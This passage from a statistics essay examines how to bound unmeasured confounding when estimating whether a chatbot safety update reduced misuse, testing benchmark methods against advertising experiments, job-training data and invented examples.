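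The fragility comes from letting a confounder explain all the remaining variance in the outcome, and the unit of analysis probably exaggerates that fragility. The survey regressions have one row per person, but frontier history varies only between counties. As in Strezhnev's study of sea levels, a county-level factor can't explain why people in the same county answer differently. The debt question has 111,853 respondents in 1,963 counties, so if counties differed only by chance, a little under 2 percent of the variance in answers would lie between them. Correcting for this would raise the breakdown point from 6 percent to roughly 40 percent. The voting and tax regressions already have one row per county, so part of the contrast between the two kinds of outcome may come from how the data are arranged. The gap is much smaller in the last column, which supports this reading.

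### Are the measured covariates a random draw?

None of these ratios is obviously the right one, and the data can't show which to use because nobody observes the confounder. In a 2025 companion paper, Diegert and colleagues therefore propose formal criteria for choosing among them. They imagine a long list of all the covariates that matter and suppose that the researcher measures a random subset. Each split into measured and unmeasured covariates gives a value of the ratio, so the ratio has a distribution over splits, much as an estimate has a distribution over samples.

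The first criterion is *consistency*. If a random half of the list is unmeasured, the two halves should become about equally important as the list grows, so a sensible ratio should approach 1. The second, *monotonicity in selection*, requires the ratio to rise as more of the list goes unmeasured. Their r_D and r_Y meet both criteria even when the covariates are correlated, but the version of δ that uses only the unpredicted part of the unmeasured variables does not.

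Suppose every covariate is the sum of independent noise and a trait that they all share, such as how heavily a person uses the chatbot. All the covariates predict exposure equally well, but only half predict misuse. As the number of covariates grows, r_D approaches 1 and δ approaches two thirds. Cinelli and Hazlett's k_D, which applies to the part of the confounder that the covariates don't predict, falls towards zero because the measured half of the covariates already captures the shared trait. An analyst who set k_D to 1 would be far too cautious. With uncorrelated covariates, k_D also approaches 1.

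The criteria are a way to choose a ratio, but they don't establish that the measured covariates in any particular study are a random draw. Treating 1 as a natural ceiling for the unmeasured factors requires something close to that assumption. In a well-planned survey, that assumption may even be cautious, since researchers choose questions whose answers they expect to matter. If they have chosen well, the factors they left out should be weaker than the ones they asked about.

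A developer logs an account's age, country, plan and product because it needs them to run the service and send bills. It rarely records what a person intends to do with an answer, how skilled they are at evading refusals, or whether they have just read about a new jailbreak. These are some of the most likely causes of misuse, so the logs systematically omit important variables. It is therefore probably optimistic to assume that the unmeasured factors are no more strongly linked to misuse than the measured ones.

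The assumption is somewhat easier to defend for the link with exposure. Advertising campaigns, holidays and news stories change both the recorded and the unrecorded traits of the people using a chatbot, and it isn't obvious that the unrecorded ones change more. Even here, the list of covariates has to be long, and no single one can dominate. A log may have only five or six useful covariates. If one factor outweighs all the others, as intent may well do for misuse, a random split leaves it unmeasured half the time, and the ratio is then far above 1.

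This can happen even with a fairly rich set of covariates. In the vote-share regression, potential agricultural yield was 118 percent as strong a predictor of frontier history as the other nine geographic variables combined. If nobody had recorded it, a researcher who assumed that the unmeasured factors were no stronger than the measured ones would have been wrong.

A developer could run the same check on its own logs. It could have a classifier judge the apparent intent of each user's first message, leave that variable out of the analysis, and test whether account age, country and plan would have bounded its strength as a confounder. The first message is the best one to use because later messages may be responses to the new model's refusals. If the routine covariates fail to bound a variable the developer can construct, it has little reason to trust the bounds they give for variables it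 can't construct.

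## Have such bounds held up against randomised experiments?

Hiding one recorded variable tests whether the other covariates would have bounded the confounding from that variable. A randomised experiment allows a stricter test because it reveals the total confounding from everything the analyst did not measure. The analyst estimates the effect from observational data, works out how far confounding could have moved the estimate, and compares both with the experimental result.

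This comparison can show that the adjusted estimate is biased, or that the truth lies outside the analyst's bound. If the adjusted estimate is 50 and the experiment gives 42, adjustment has left a bias of 8, but a bound from 24 to 76 has still held because it contains 42. Researchers who make these comparisons mainly report the bias, but some publish enough figures to check a bound too.

### Fifteen advertising experiments

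The tests with data most like usage logs come from Facebook. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) analysed 15 American advertising campaigns from 2015, with about 500 million user observations. In each campaign, Facebook randomly assigned users to a control group, which never saw the ad, or a test group, which could see it. Whether test users saw the ad depended on how often they visited Facebook and whether its software predicted they would buy. The researchers measured the ad's true effect from the experiment. They then discarded the control group and compared test users who had seen the ad with those who hadn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would.

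They adjusted for four sets of covariates: Facebook data such as age, number of friends and days active; census data on the user's neighbourhood; recent activity on the site; and a score that condenses thousands of behavioural variables. Purchases were about as rare as flagged replies. One retailer's campaign recorded about 19 purchases per 100,000 users, close to the rate of 17.9 per 100,000 for violent wrongdoing in the OpenAI samples.

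In half of the 14 ad campaigns that tracked purchases, the estimates were still off by more than a factor of three after adjustment, whichever method the researchers used. Most were too high because the people who saw an ad were already more likely to buy.

### Would the covariates have given warning?

The published figures also allow a simple test of a bound. Suppose the analyst assumes that unmeasured factors could move the estimate no further than the measured covariates did. This is McClean and colleagues' condition with Γ set to 1, except that the analyst drops all the covariates at once instead of only one.

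In the retailer's campaign (number 4 below), the ad seemed to cause 76 percent of the purchases by people who saw it. Adjustment reduced this to 50 percent, a change of 26 points, so the range extends 26 points either side of 50, from 24 to 76 percent. The experiment gave 42 percent.

In eight of the 14 campaigns, the range contains both the experimental result and zero, so it is correct but can't show whether the ad worked. These are the other six:

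| Campaign | Purchases credited to the ad, unadjusted | Adjusted | Range | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 50% | 24–76% | 42% |
| 14 | 78% | 50% | 21–78% | 38% |
| 5 | 87% | 75% | 64–87% | 82% |
| 1 | 68% | 48% | 28–68% | 23% |
| 12 | 70% | 45% | 20–70% | 1% |
| 9 | 98% | 95% | 91–98% | 2% |

The range contains the experiment's result in 11 of 14 campaigns, but misses it in three of the six where the range would have supported a claim that the ad worked. The miss in campaign 1 may be due to chance, since the experiment's own 95 percent interval reaches 32 percent, but chance can't explain the other two.

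Campaign 9 is the most worrying, because its range is the narrowest and the furthest from the truth. Only 6.6 percent of the test group saw the ad, and Gordon and colleagues suspect that this let the software be highly selective in picking the people most likely to respond. The covariates captured almost none of that selection, so adjusting for them barely changed the estimate. An analyst could easily have mistaken this for a sign of little confounding.

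The result also depends on the scale. Advertisers usually report *lift*, the extra purchases as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway. Measured in lift, the range contains the experimental result in all 14 campaigns, but it also includes zero each time. In campaign 9, adjustment reduces the lift from 4,074 to 1,724 percent, but the share of purchases credited to the ad falls by only three percentage points. The regressions used for misuse estimate a difference in rates, so the table is the better guide.

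### How strong the missing factor had to be

In their own sensitivity analysis, Gordon and colleagues simulated for each campaign an unmeasured variable that would make the adjusted estimate match the experiment's. They then compared the extra variance in exposure and in purchases that this variable explained with the variance that all the recorded covariates explained together.

In campaign 4, the missing factor had to be only about as strong as the census data, which accounted for 7 percent of what the covariates explained about exposure and 5 percent of what they explained about purchases. In campaign 1, it had to be as strong as the behavioural score, which accounted for about 40 percent of each. In campaign 9, it had to be five to ten times as strong as all the covariates combined.

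Six of the 14 campaigns needed little extra information, six needed roughly as much as one or two of the covariate sets provided, and two (9 and 12) needed far more than all the sets together. A benchmark of all the recorded covariates would therefore probably have covered the missing factor in about 12 campaigns. The census data alone would have been too weak a benchmark in many campaigns, because these data never accounted for more than a tenth of the explained variation in exposure.

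This is the closest real-data check of benchmarking among the advertising studies, but it doesn't test Cinelli and Hazlett's formula, because it compares increases in ordinary R² rather than partial R² values and treats the covariates as one group. It also starts from the experimental result, which an analyst with only observational data doesn't have.

### More experiments and more covariates

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison with richer data on 663 Facebook experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. They had more than 5,000 features for each user, including Facebook's own predictions of who would respond to an ad, and they fitted the adjustment models with deep learning.

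The errors were still large. For purchases and sign-ups, the median lift was 5 percent in the experiments but 24 percent when estimated with the better of the two observational methods. That method's estimates differed significantly from the experimental results for about three quarters of all outcomes.

The study also indicates how often the simple bound would have held. When less than half of the original bias remains after adjustment, the covariates have removed more bias than they left, so the range contains the truth. This happened for 60 percent of purchases and sign-ups, 66 percent of intermediate steps such as adding an item to a basket, and 52 percent of early steps such as viewing a page. In the other cases, the range misses the truth unless the adjustment overshot it. These figures use lift, which is usually the more forgiving scale.

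Gordon and colleagues consider this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". An auction determines who sees each ad, and platforms typically don't keep the details of every auction. Even logs with many other features therefore lack much of what determined exposure.

### When the logs hold the right covariate

Another Facebook experiment had a much better result. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) studied whether people share a web link because a friend has shared it. Facebook randomly hid some friends' posts, which gave the true effect. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experimental control group with 677 million observations of people who had not been exposed to the link.

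The unadjusted comparison overstated the effect by 320 percent. Adjusting for demographic variables removed little of this bias. Adjusting for a measure of closely related past behaviour removed 91 percent of it, and a model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97 percent. The final estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

These figures show how much a bound depends on which covariates are in the log, even when the confounding is the same. An analyst who had only demographics would have seen the estimate barely move after adjustment, and a bound that assumed a confounder as strong as demographics would have been too narrow to cover the bias. If the log had recorded the related behaviour, the covariates would have removed about ten times as much bias as they left, so the bound would have held easily.

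For misuse, the natural counterpart is an account's record of the same kind of violation. But Eckles and Bakshy warn that their results are less encouraging for rare or new behaviours. Most accounts have no record of seeking help with a violent crime, and no account has a record of using a jailbreak that is new.

### Job training and a misleading benchmark

The best-known comparison of this kind uses data from the National Supported Work programme, which offered job training to disadvantaged Americans in the 1970s and chose participants at random. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys and found that standard methods often failed to recover the experimental result. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), Imbens and Xu re-examined the data with modern methods.

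In the most widely used subset, the experiment found that training raised men's 1978 earnings by $1,794. Adjusted estimates using a comparison group from the Current Population Survey (CPS) came fairly close, ranging from $1,023 to $1,729. Imbens and Xu then ran a *placebo test*, which estimates the effect on an outcome that the treatment cannot have changed, in this case earnings in 1975, before the training. The estimates should have been about zero, but every method gave one between −$1,097 and −$1,587. Imbens and Xu conclude that agreement with the experiment may have given researchers false confidence.

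Their supplement, *Online Supplementary Materials for Imbens and Xu (2025)*, applies Cinelli and Hazlett's method with 1975 earnings as the benchmark. It uses the CPS group and a second group from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), after removing people very likely or very unlikely to be trainees.

| Confounder's strength relative to 1975 earnings | Estimate with CPS group | Estimate with PSID group |
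|---|---|---|
| No confounder | $1,900 | $2,500 |
| Equal | $1,871 | −$271 |
| Twice | $1,835 | −$3,199 |
| Three times | $1,800 | −$4,727 |

No experimental figure exists for exactly these samples. For another reduced PSID sample, the experimental figure was $306, which lies between the first two estimates in the PSID column. The benchmark would therefore have been a useful warning there.

With the CPS group, a confounder three times as strong as 1975 earnings changes the estimate by only $100. The full experiment's $1,794 is close to the estimate, so there is no sign that the bound failed. But that figure has a standard error of $671, so the agreement can't validate a range $100 wide. The placebo test suggests that differences of more than $1,000 were possible. However, it leaves out 1975 earnings as a covariate, and including them may remove much of those differences.

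### Why matching can shrink the benchmark

LaLonde's original sample of men provides a clearer test. Imbens and Xu report estimates for the full comparison groups and for smaller groups that they matched to the trainees on recorded traits. The range below again assumes that unmeasured factors could move the estimate as far as the covariates did in the regression.

| Comparison group | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Range | Experiment |
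|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, full | −$8,870 | −$792 | −$8,870 to $7,286 | $886 |
| CPS, matched | −$356 | −$369 | −$382 to −$356 | $802 |
| PSID, full | −$15,578 | −$1,581 | −$15,578 to $12,416 | $886 |
| PSID, matched | −$3,468 | −$3,153 | −$3,468 to −$2,838 | $569 |

The ranges for the full groups contain the truth but are far too wide to be useful, while those for the matched groups are narrow but do not contain it. Sampling error could explain the gap for the matched CPS group, but the gap of about $3,700 for the matched PSID group is too large for that.

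Matching selects comparison men who already resemble the trainees, so adjusting for the same traits again changes little. The traits then look like weak confounders, although they were very strong ones before matching. Matching may not have reduced the unmeasured differences as well. A developer would have the same problem if it matched conversations from before and after an update on account age and country, then used those covariates as benchmarks. It should measure the covariates' strength before matching.

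### Recent tests with a known answer

Several newer papers test bounds against bias that the researchers introduced themselves. *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* (2025) studies trials that add outside patients to the control group. It uses the flexible bias formula from *Long Story Short*, and the resulting bounds consistently contained the true bias in simulations.

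*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an unmeasured trait changes the size of a treatment's effect and differs between the trial and the target population. Its bounds contained the true value zero percent of the time when the assumed strength was too low, but did contain it once the assumed strength exceeded the real one. Adding sampling error raised coverage to 100 percent even with an assumed strength of zero, because the estimates were unbiased on average in that test. An interval can therefore contain the true value because the data are noisy, so coverage alone does not show that the benchmark was good.

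*Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) finds that informal benchmarking has a weakness similar to the one shown in Cinelli and Hazlett's simulation. A formal bound avoids this weakness, but the analyst must still supply the right strength of confounding. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) cautions that comparisons with measured covariates cannot rule out confounding. Simulations can confirm the algebra, but a developer can't use them to learn how its unrecorded variables compare with its recorded ones.

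### From advertisements to safety updates

The Facebook studies are most relevant to an update that reaches some accounts before others, especially if the order depends on how people use the system. They support benchmarking against all the recorded covariates together. They give little support for treating a result as safe because overturning it would take a confounder many times stronger than a single recorded covariate. The studies are less informative about an update that reaches everyone on the same day, because their confounding came from differences between people who did and did not see an ad during a single campaign. A before-and-after comparison can also be confounded by events that affect everyone at once.

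In the invented example with new accounts, adjusting for account age reduces the estimated fall in violent wrongdoing from 9.0 to about 8.4 per 100,000. The rule used for the advertising campaigns then gives a range of 7.8 to 9.0. This range is narrow, but so was the range for campaign 9, where the covariates had missed nearly all the confounding. Before relying on the range of 7.8 to 9.0, the developer would need evidence that account age captures an important part of how its users changed.

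## How can a change in who uses the system be adjusted for, and the rest bounded?

Data from Claude suggest that account age explains only a small part of how chatbot use changes. In figures Anthropic published in March 2026, people who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38 percent of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44 percent for the newest users. Replacing every year-old account with a new one would therefore raise personal use by 6 percentage points. Personal use rose by 7 points between November and February, though nowhere near all users were replaced in that time. A developer that adjusted only for account age would have missed most of that shift.

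A developer can do better by sorting conversations into finer groups and adjusting for the change in each group's share. It then has to bound whatever the groups don't capture.

### Shares and rates

The overall misuse rate is the average of the groups' misuse rates, weighted by each group's share of conversations. In the invented example below, the update works, but the tinkerers' share of conversations also halves. Rates are per 100,000 conversations.

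| | Share before | Rate before | Share after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkerers | 20% | 200 | 10% | 160 |
| Everyone else | 80% | 20 | 90% | 10 |
| All users | 100% | 56 | 100% | 25 |

The overall rate falls by 31, or 55 percent. To remove the part that comes from the change in users, the developer reweights the later conversations so that tinkerers again make up 20 percent of them. Each later conversation with a tinkerer counts 20/10 = 2 times, and every other one counts 80/90 = 0.89 times. The reweighted rate is 0.20 × 160 + 0.80 × 10 = 40, so the fall splits into two parts:

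56 − 25 = (56 − 40) + (40 − 25) = 16 + 15

Lower rates within the groups account for 16, and the composition shift for 15.

With many covariates, there are too many groups for a table. The developer can instead fit a model that uses the covariates to predict whether a conversation comes from the earlier or later period, then weight each later conversation by its predicted odds of coming from the earlier period. As with benchmarks, the covariates should date from before the release.

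Reweighting fails if one kind of earlier user has disappeared, because no later conversations can represent theirs. If only a few such users remain, their conversations get very large weights, and a handful of flagged replies can determine the result.

### Which users should the estimate describe?

In the example, the update lowers the rate by 40 among tinkerers and by 10 among everyone else, so its average effect depends on the mix of users. The average reduction is 16 with the earlier mix and 0.10 × 40 + 0.90 × 10 = 13 with the later mix. The percentage reduction, however, is larger with the later mix. Those users would have had a rate of 38 without the update, so their rate falls by 34 percent, compared with 29 percent for the earlier mix.

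A regression with a single coefficient for the update gives 14.1 if the two periods have the same number of conversations. The regression gives extra weight to groups that are evenly split between the periods, so this figure describes neither population.

Even the direction of the effect can depend on the mix of users. Suppose refusals provoked tinkerers into finding better ways around them, raising the tinkerers' misuse rate by 30, while everyone else's rate fell by 5. The update would then raise overall misuse by 2 with the earlier mix and lower it by 1.5 with the later one.

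The later users are the natural choice if the developer wants to know what the update did for the people who had it. A fixed reference mix of users is better for comparing several releases. Either is defensible, but the developer should choose before it sees the results so that it can't pick whichever makes the update look better.

### How fast do chatbot users change?

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of ChatGPT's consumer product up to July 2025, found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of all use. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that among users with typically masculine or feminine names, the share with feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025.

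The changes have continued since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Haiti and the Dominican Republic each climbed nine places in a single quarter in the ranking of countries by messages per person, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

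Different users also talk about different topics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that men devoted more of their conversations to programming, finance and religion, while women devoted more of theirs to health, content creation and education.

These demographic changes are still too slow to explain a fall like the 36 percent drop in violent wrongdoing over about three months. The share of users with typically masculine names fell from 63 to 48 percent over 18 months. Even if these users had produced all the misuse, at a constant rate per user, the change would have cut misuse by 24 percent over those 18 months, and by only 4 or 5 percent in a typical three months.

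What people use a chatbot for can change much faster. For example, the three-month fall in coursework on Claude.ai would alone have made any kind of misuse that occurred only in coursework 37 percent rarer. Some changes take only days. Anthropic reported in June that tax-related conversations were eight times as common just before the American tax deadline in April 2026 as on an average day in May.

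Individual users also change their habits. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Reweighting by country or age can't remove this kind of change, because each person stays in the same group throughout. OpenAI also left banned users, who matter most for misuse, out of that calculation.

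OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives shares of messages by age group, type of name and topic from July 2024 to September 2026. Outsiders can use these shares to calculate the most that a demographic shift could have contributed to a change in misuse after any recent release. To adjust for the shift by reweighting, they would also need the misuse rate within each group.

### A rise that topics could not explain

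Sharma and colleagues found a rise in potentially distorting conversations in user feedback, and they had data on both the shares and the rates behind it. These conversations aren't misuse, but interpreting the trend poses the same problem. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, the researchers drew a sample, stratified by month, of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and had a classifier label the topics.

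The rate rose but stayed below 10 percent throughout. A shift toward riskier topics could explain part of the rise, since all six topics with the highest rates became more common. But the rates within those topics also rose, so the shift cannot explain all of it.

Conversations in which users seemed vulnerable also became much more common. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, that more vulnerable people may have begun to leave feedback, or that people's lives may have become harder, which they consider unlikely. They say they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

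The last of these could happen without any change in the users. As models improve, people have fewer basic failures to complain about. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially distorting and 400 are complaints about failures. If the complaints halve and nothing else changes, the total falls to 800, and the share that is potentially distorting rises from 5 to 6.25 percent.

The sharpest rise came around the release of two new models, but it took several months, and Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the release cannot fully explain it. A new model may also have changed who used Claude and how. If so, the shift in topics would be partly an effect of the release, and reweighting by topic would remove some of what the developer wants to measure.

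They also found that the riskiest topics tended to have higher rates in the months when they were more popular. This may be because the people who arrive in a topic differ from those already there. If so, reweighting by topic would count the newcomers' higher rate as a change in the model's behavior. A change in the relative sizes of groups can therefore be a sign that the people within each group have also changed in ways that weren't measured.

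### A bound on what the weights leave out

Reweighting would remove the whole composition shift if the weights reflected every relevant trait. Huang and Pimentel (2023), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators results in more informative bounds*, calculate how wrong the estimate can be when one is missing. Write w for the weights the analyst has and w* for the ideal weights, which also allow for the confounder. The ideal weights vary more, because they correct for an additional difference between the two groups. The strength of the confounder is the share of their variance that the analyst's weights lack:

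R² = 1 − var(w) / var(w*)

The largest possible bias is then

√( 1 − cor(w, Y)² ) · √( R²/(1 − R²) · var(w) · var(Y) )

where Y is the outcome and the analyst calculates the variances and the correlation in the reweighted group. The first factor limits how closely the missing part of the weights can follow the outcome, given how closely the existing weights already do. The ratio R²/(1 − R²) has no upper limit, as in Cinelli and Hazlett's formula.

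An older method limits how wrong any single weight can be, so one small group with an extreme change can determine the whole bound. Huang and Pimentel limit the variance of the errors in the weights, which allows a few weights to be badly wrong as long as most are nearly right. For confidence intervals, they repeatedly resample the data and recalculate the weights and the bound.

To benchmark against a covariate j, the analyst drops it, recalculates the weights as w₋j, and computes

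R²₋j = 1 − var(w₋j) / var(w)

benchmark = R²₋j / (1 + R²₋j)

This is the R² of a confounder that would add as much variance to the weights as the covariate did. In Huang and Pimentel's example, 234 Americans who had eaten more than 12 servings of fish or shellfish in the past month had about four times as much mercury in their blood as 873 others, after weighting for traits such as age, income and race. The confidence interval includes zero once R² reaches 57 percent. Race has the highest benchmark, at 19 percent, so a confounder would have to be about three times as imbalanced as race, which Huang and Pimentel consider implausible.

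They suggest also dropping related covariates together, since dropping income alone may change little while education is still in the model.

The bound is much less reassuring for rare misuse. In the earlier invented example, in which new accounts fell from 12 to 10 percent of traffic, reweighting leaves a fall in violent wrongdoing of about 8.5 per 100,000. The weights have a variance of 0.0044, and the largest possible bias is

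84 × √( R²/(1 − R²) ) per 100,000

An R² of 1 percent is enough to erase the fall. The benchmark for account age is 50 percent, as it is for any model's only covariate. A confounder one fiftieth as imbalanced as account age could therefore explain the whole result.

This is so pessimistic because the formula allows the missing part of the weights to be almost perfectly correlated with misuse. Huang and Pimentel also let the analyst assume a weaker correlation. If that correlation were no stronger than the one between the account-age weights and misuse, R² would have to be 99.6 percent to erase the fall. The small group described earlier, which produced every flagged reply from 1 percent of traffic, has an R² of about 30 percent and erases the fall completely. The threshold depends almost entirely on how concentrated misuse is among the users whose share changed, and that concentration cannot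 be determined from the weights.

### From a test group to all users

Suppose the developer first tries the update in a randomised test among volunteers. Randomisation removes the confounding, but the volunteers may respond differently from other users. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* opens with a similar case, in which a company tests a feature on power users and then releases it to everyone. If the test and the full user base differ in an unmeasured trait U, then

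effect on all users = effect in the test + moderation × imbalance

Here the analyst has already adjusted the effect in the test for the measured covariates. Moderation is how much the effect changes when U increases by one unit. Imbalance compares people with the same covariates, and is the average of U among all users minus its average in the test.

Suppose tinkerers are 30 percent of the volunteers but 10 percent of all users, and the update again lowers their rate by 40 and everyone else's by 10. The average reduction in the test is 0.30 × 40 + 0.70 × 10 = 19. Moderation, the difference between the two groups' reductions, is 40 − 10 = 30. Imbalance, the tinkerers' share of all users minus their share of the volunteers, is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. Their product is −6, so the average reduction across all users is 19 − 6 = 13.

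A trait matters here only if it changes the size of the update's effect. Suppose tinkerers misused the chatbot ten times as often as other people, but the update lowered both groups' rates by the same amount. Having too many tinkerers in the test would then cause no bias, although having too many in one period of a before-and-after comparison would.

The method also has a version in partial R²:

|bias| ≤ σ · √( R²_{effect~U|X} · R²_{S~U|X} / ( var(S) · (1 − R²_{S~X}) ) )

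S is 1 for people in the test and 0 for people in the full user base, and σ is the standard deviation of the effect among conversations with the same covariates. The formula assumes that the effect changes linearly with U and that the imbalance is the same at every value of the covariates.

Each conversation in the test takes place under only one version of the model, so nobody can observe σ directly. Its suggested upper bound is the square root of the sum of the outcome's variances under the two versions. With the violent-wrongdoing rates, that bound is about 2,020 per 100,000, over 200 times the effect. If the test and the comparison sample were equally large and there were no covariates, a trait that explained 0.22 percent of the variation in the effect and the same share of the variation in test membership could erase the result.

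The paper calls the product of these two partial R² values the robustness value, so it is not comparable with the figure of the same name in Cinelli and Hazlett's method. In the paper's example, an unmeasured trait would need a product of 0.04 to reverse the result, twice the 0.02 for age, the strongest measured covariate. But this comparison uses age's partial R² values without converting them as Cinelli and Hazlett do, so it probably understates how much a trait as strong as age could change the result.

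### Do measured shifts predict unmeasured ones?

All of these bounds require a judgement about how large the unmeasured shift is compared with the measured one. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested whether the measured shift is a useful guide to the unmeasured one. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites on 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, they predicted the second site's result from the first site's full results and only the traits of the second site's participants, such as age, gender, education, income and political views. They then compared the prediction with the actual result.

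Reweighting alone did poorly. Its prediction intervals, which assumed that the recorded traits explained all the differences between sites, contained the true result less often than the intended 95 percent. They sometimes did worse than intervals that ignored the differences, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in recorded traits explained less than a tenth of the differences between sites.

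The size of the measured shift was more useful. Jin and colleagues divided each trait's change in average by its standard deviation and combined these figures into one measure. For the unmeasured shift, they took the part of the change in the result that the traits did not explain and divided it by its own standard deviation. On these scales, the unmeasured shift was usually smaller than the measured one. Intervals based on the assumption that it was never larger reached 95 percent coverage in most cases and were much narrower than worst-case intervals.

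They attribute this to many small, random influences that make participants differ between sites and affect recorded and unrecorded traits alike. They don't expect the pattern to hold if the recruitment method changes, for example if one study uses students and the next only middle-aged people.

For violent wrongdoing, the rule gives a range too wide to be useful. The share of new accounts changed by 2 percentage points, or 0.067 standard deviations. An equally large unmeasured shift could move the misuse rate by 84 per 100,000, ten times the estimated fall. Huang and Pimentel's formula gives the same figure when the confounder is as imbalanced as account age.

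The rule is probably far too cautious here, because most of the variation in misuse comes from which conversations the classifier flags, and a random shift in the population does not affect that variation. Jin and colleagues estimated the usual ratio between the two kinds of shift from data on other hypotheses at the same sites, when they had such data. A developer could do the same with pairs of earlier periods that had no update between them. It would reweight one period to match the other, then compare the remaining change in misuse with the change in recorded traits.

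A ratio from quiet periods may still be too low for a release. The mix of chatbot users has been shifting steadily towards older people and more countries, which looks less like random variation than the differences between laboratories do. Advertising campaigns and publicity around a new model are closer to a change in recruitment, and can bring in a particular kind of user in the same week as the update.

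## Can the method cover whatever else changed at the time of release?

Things other than the mix of users can also change around a release. The developer may cut its prices or edit the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A rival may launch a model, or a news story may prompt many questions about weapons. If every user gets the update on the same date, whether a user has it depends only on the date, and any other lasting change that starts that day coincides exactly with the update.

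### An event on the release date

Let Z be 0 before such an event and 1 afterwards. If the event starts on the release date, Z equals D on every day in the log. The imbalance in Cinelli and Hazlett's "impact times imbalance" is then 1, so the bias equals the event's effect on misuse. In the partial R² version, the event's partial R² with the update is 1, so R²/(1 − R²) is infinite and the possible bias has no limit. We can't use the log to estimate the event's effect separately, because it contains no day with the event but without the update.

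An event that misses the date by a few days is nearly as bad. Suppose the log covers 60 days before the release and 60 days after it, and a lasting change begins k days after the release. With no covariates,

R²_{D~Z} = (60 − k) / (60 + k)

R²_{D~Z} / (1 − R²_{D~Z}) = (60 − k) / 2k

The daily estimate for violent wrongdoing has an f of 0.33. The table shows how much of the remaining variance in daily misuse rates the event would have to explain to reduce an estimate with that f to zero.

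| Start of the event | Partial R² with the update | Partial R² with daily misuse needed to erase the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Release day | 100% | No minimum |
| 1 day later | 97% | 0.4% |
| 7 days later | 79% | 2.9% |
| 14 days later | 62% | 6.6% |
| 30 days later | 33% | 22% |

The robustness value for the same f is 28 percent on the daily scale that Strezhnev recommends, but this does not rule out confounding by an event in release week.

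More changes could confound the comparison between the OpenAI samples behind the violent-wrongdoing figures, because there is a 39-day gap between the samples. Any lasting change that started in that gap has a partial R² of 1 with the change of model, just as if it had started on release day.

Covariate benchmarks don't help with other events at the time of release. In the earlier invented example, the new accounts had a partial R² of 0.07 percent with the update. For an event on the release date, the partial R² would be about 1,400 times as large. How quickly the user base changes is unrelated to whether a rival launched a model in the same week. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) extends covariate benchmarks to studies that compare trends in treated and untreated groups, but it still compares omitted pre-treatment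 traits with recorded ones.

Adjusting for covariates removes an event's influence only to the extent that the event acts through them. For example, adjusting for account age removes part of the influence of a price cut that brings in new accounts. But a news story may change what the same people ask without changing the mix of account ages or countries, in which case adjusting for those covariates would not remove its influence.

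If the developer made the other change, it can count that change as part of the update. The estimate then describes their combined effect, which may be all an outsider wants to know, although it can't show which part worked. This approach doesn't work for events outside the developer's control.

### Extending the earlier series

Interrupted time series analysis is a common design for a measure with a single start date. The analyst fits a line to the rates before that date, extends it, and takes the gap between the extended line and the later rates as the effect. This accounts for a steady trend, which a simple before-and-after comparison would mistake for an effect. But as Linden (2026) points out in *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis*, the design assumes that no other event affects the outcome when the measure starts. A long, smooth series before the release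 makes the extended line more precise, but it doesn't make that assumption more likely to hold.

A control series can relax the assumption. For an update that reaches all users of a chatbot, the control might be another product without the update, or a kind of misuse that the update did not target. Subtracting one series from the other removes the effect of any event that moves both equally.

Linden demonstrates this with Proposition 99, which California's voters approved in 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking efforts across the state. Afterwards, yearly cigarette sales per person fell faster in California than in Colorado, by an extra 1.76 packs each year (95 percent interval 0.28 to 3.24). Colorado had neither the tax increase nor the anti-smoking efforts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of one from the other.

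Linden's design uses Idaho and Montana as one control group and adds Colorado as a second, to remove bias that a single control might leave. But the first group cancels out of the algebra, as Linden acknowledges, so the estimate is the same as one from a comparison with Colorado alone. Having two groups is still useful for checking whether the controls changed in similar ways.

Even when comparisons with two other products give the same estimate, both can be far off. Suppose misuse falls by 15 per 100,000 on the chatbot and by 5 on each of the other products, so both comparisons put the effect at −10. If a news story about the chatbot would have cut its misuse by 12 without the update, the true effect is −3 and both estimates are off by 7. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) shows that the difference between the two estimates depends only on how misuse changed on one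 comparison product relative to the other, so their agreement doesn't rule out this error. Users may also take refused requests to the other products, which would raise misuse there and make the estimated effect too large.

### Past drift as the yardstick

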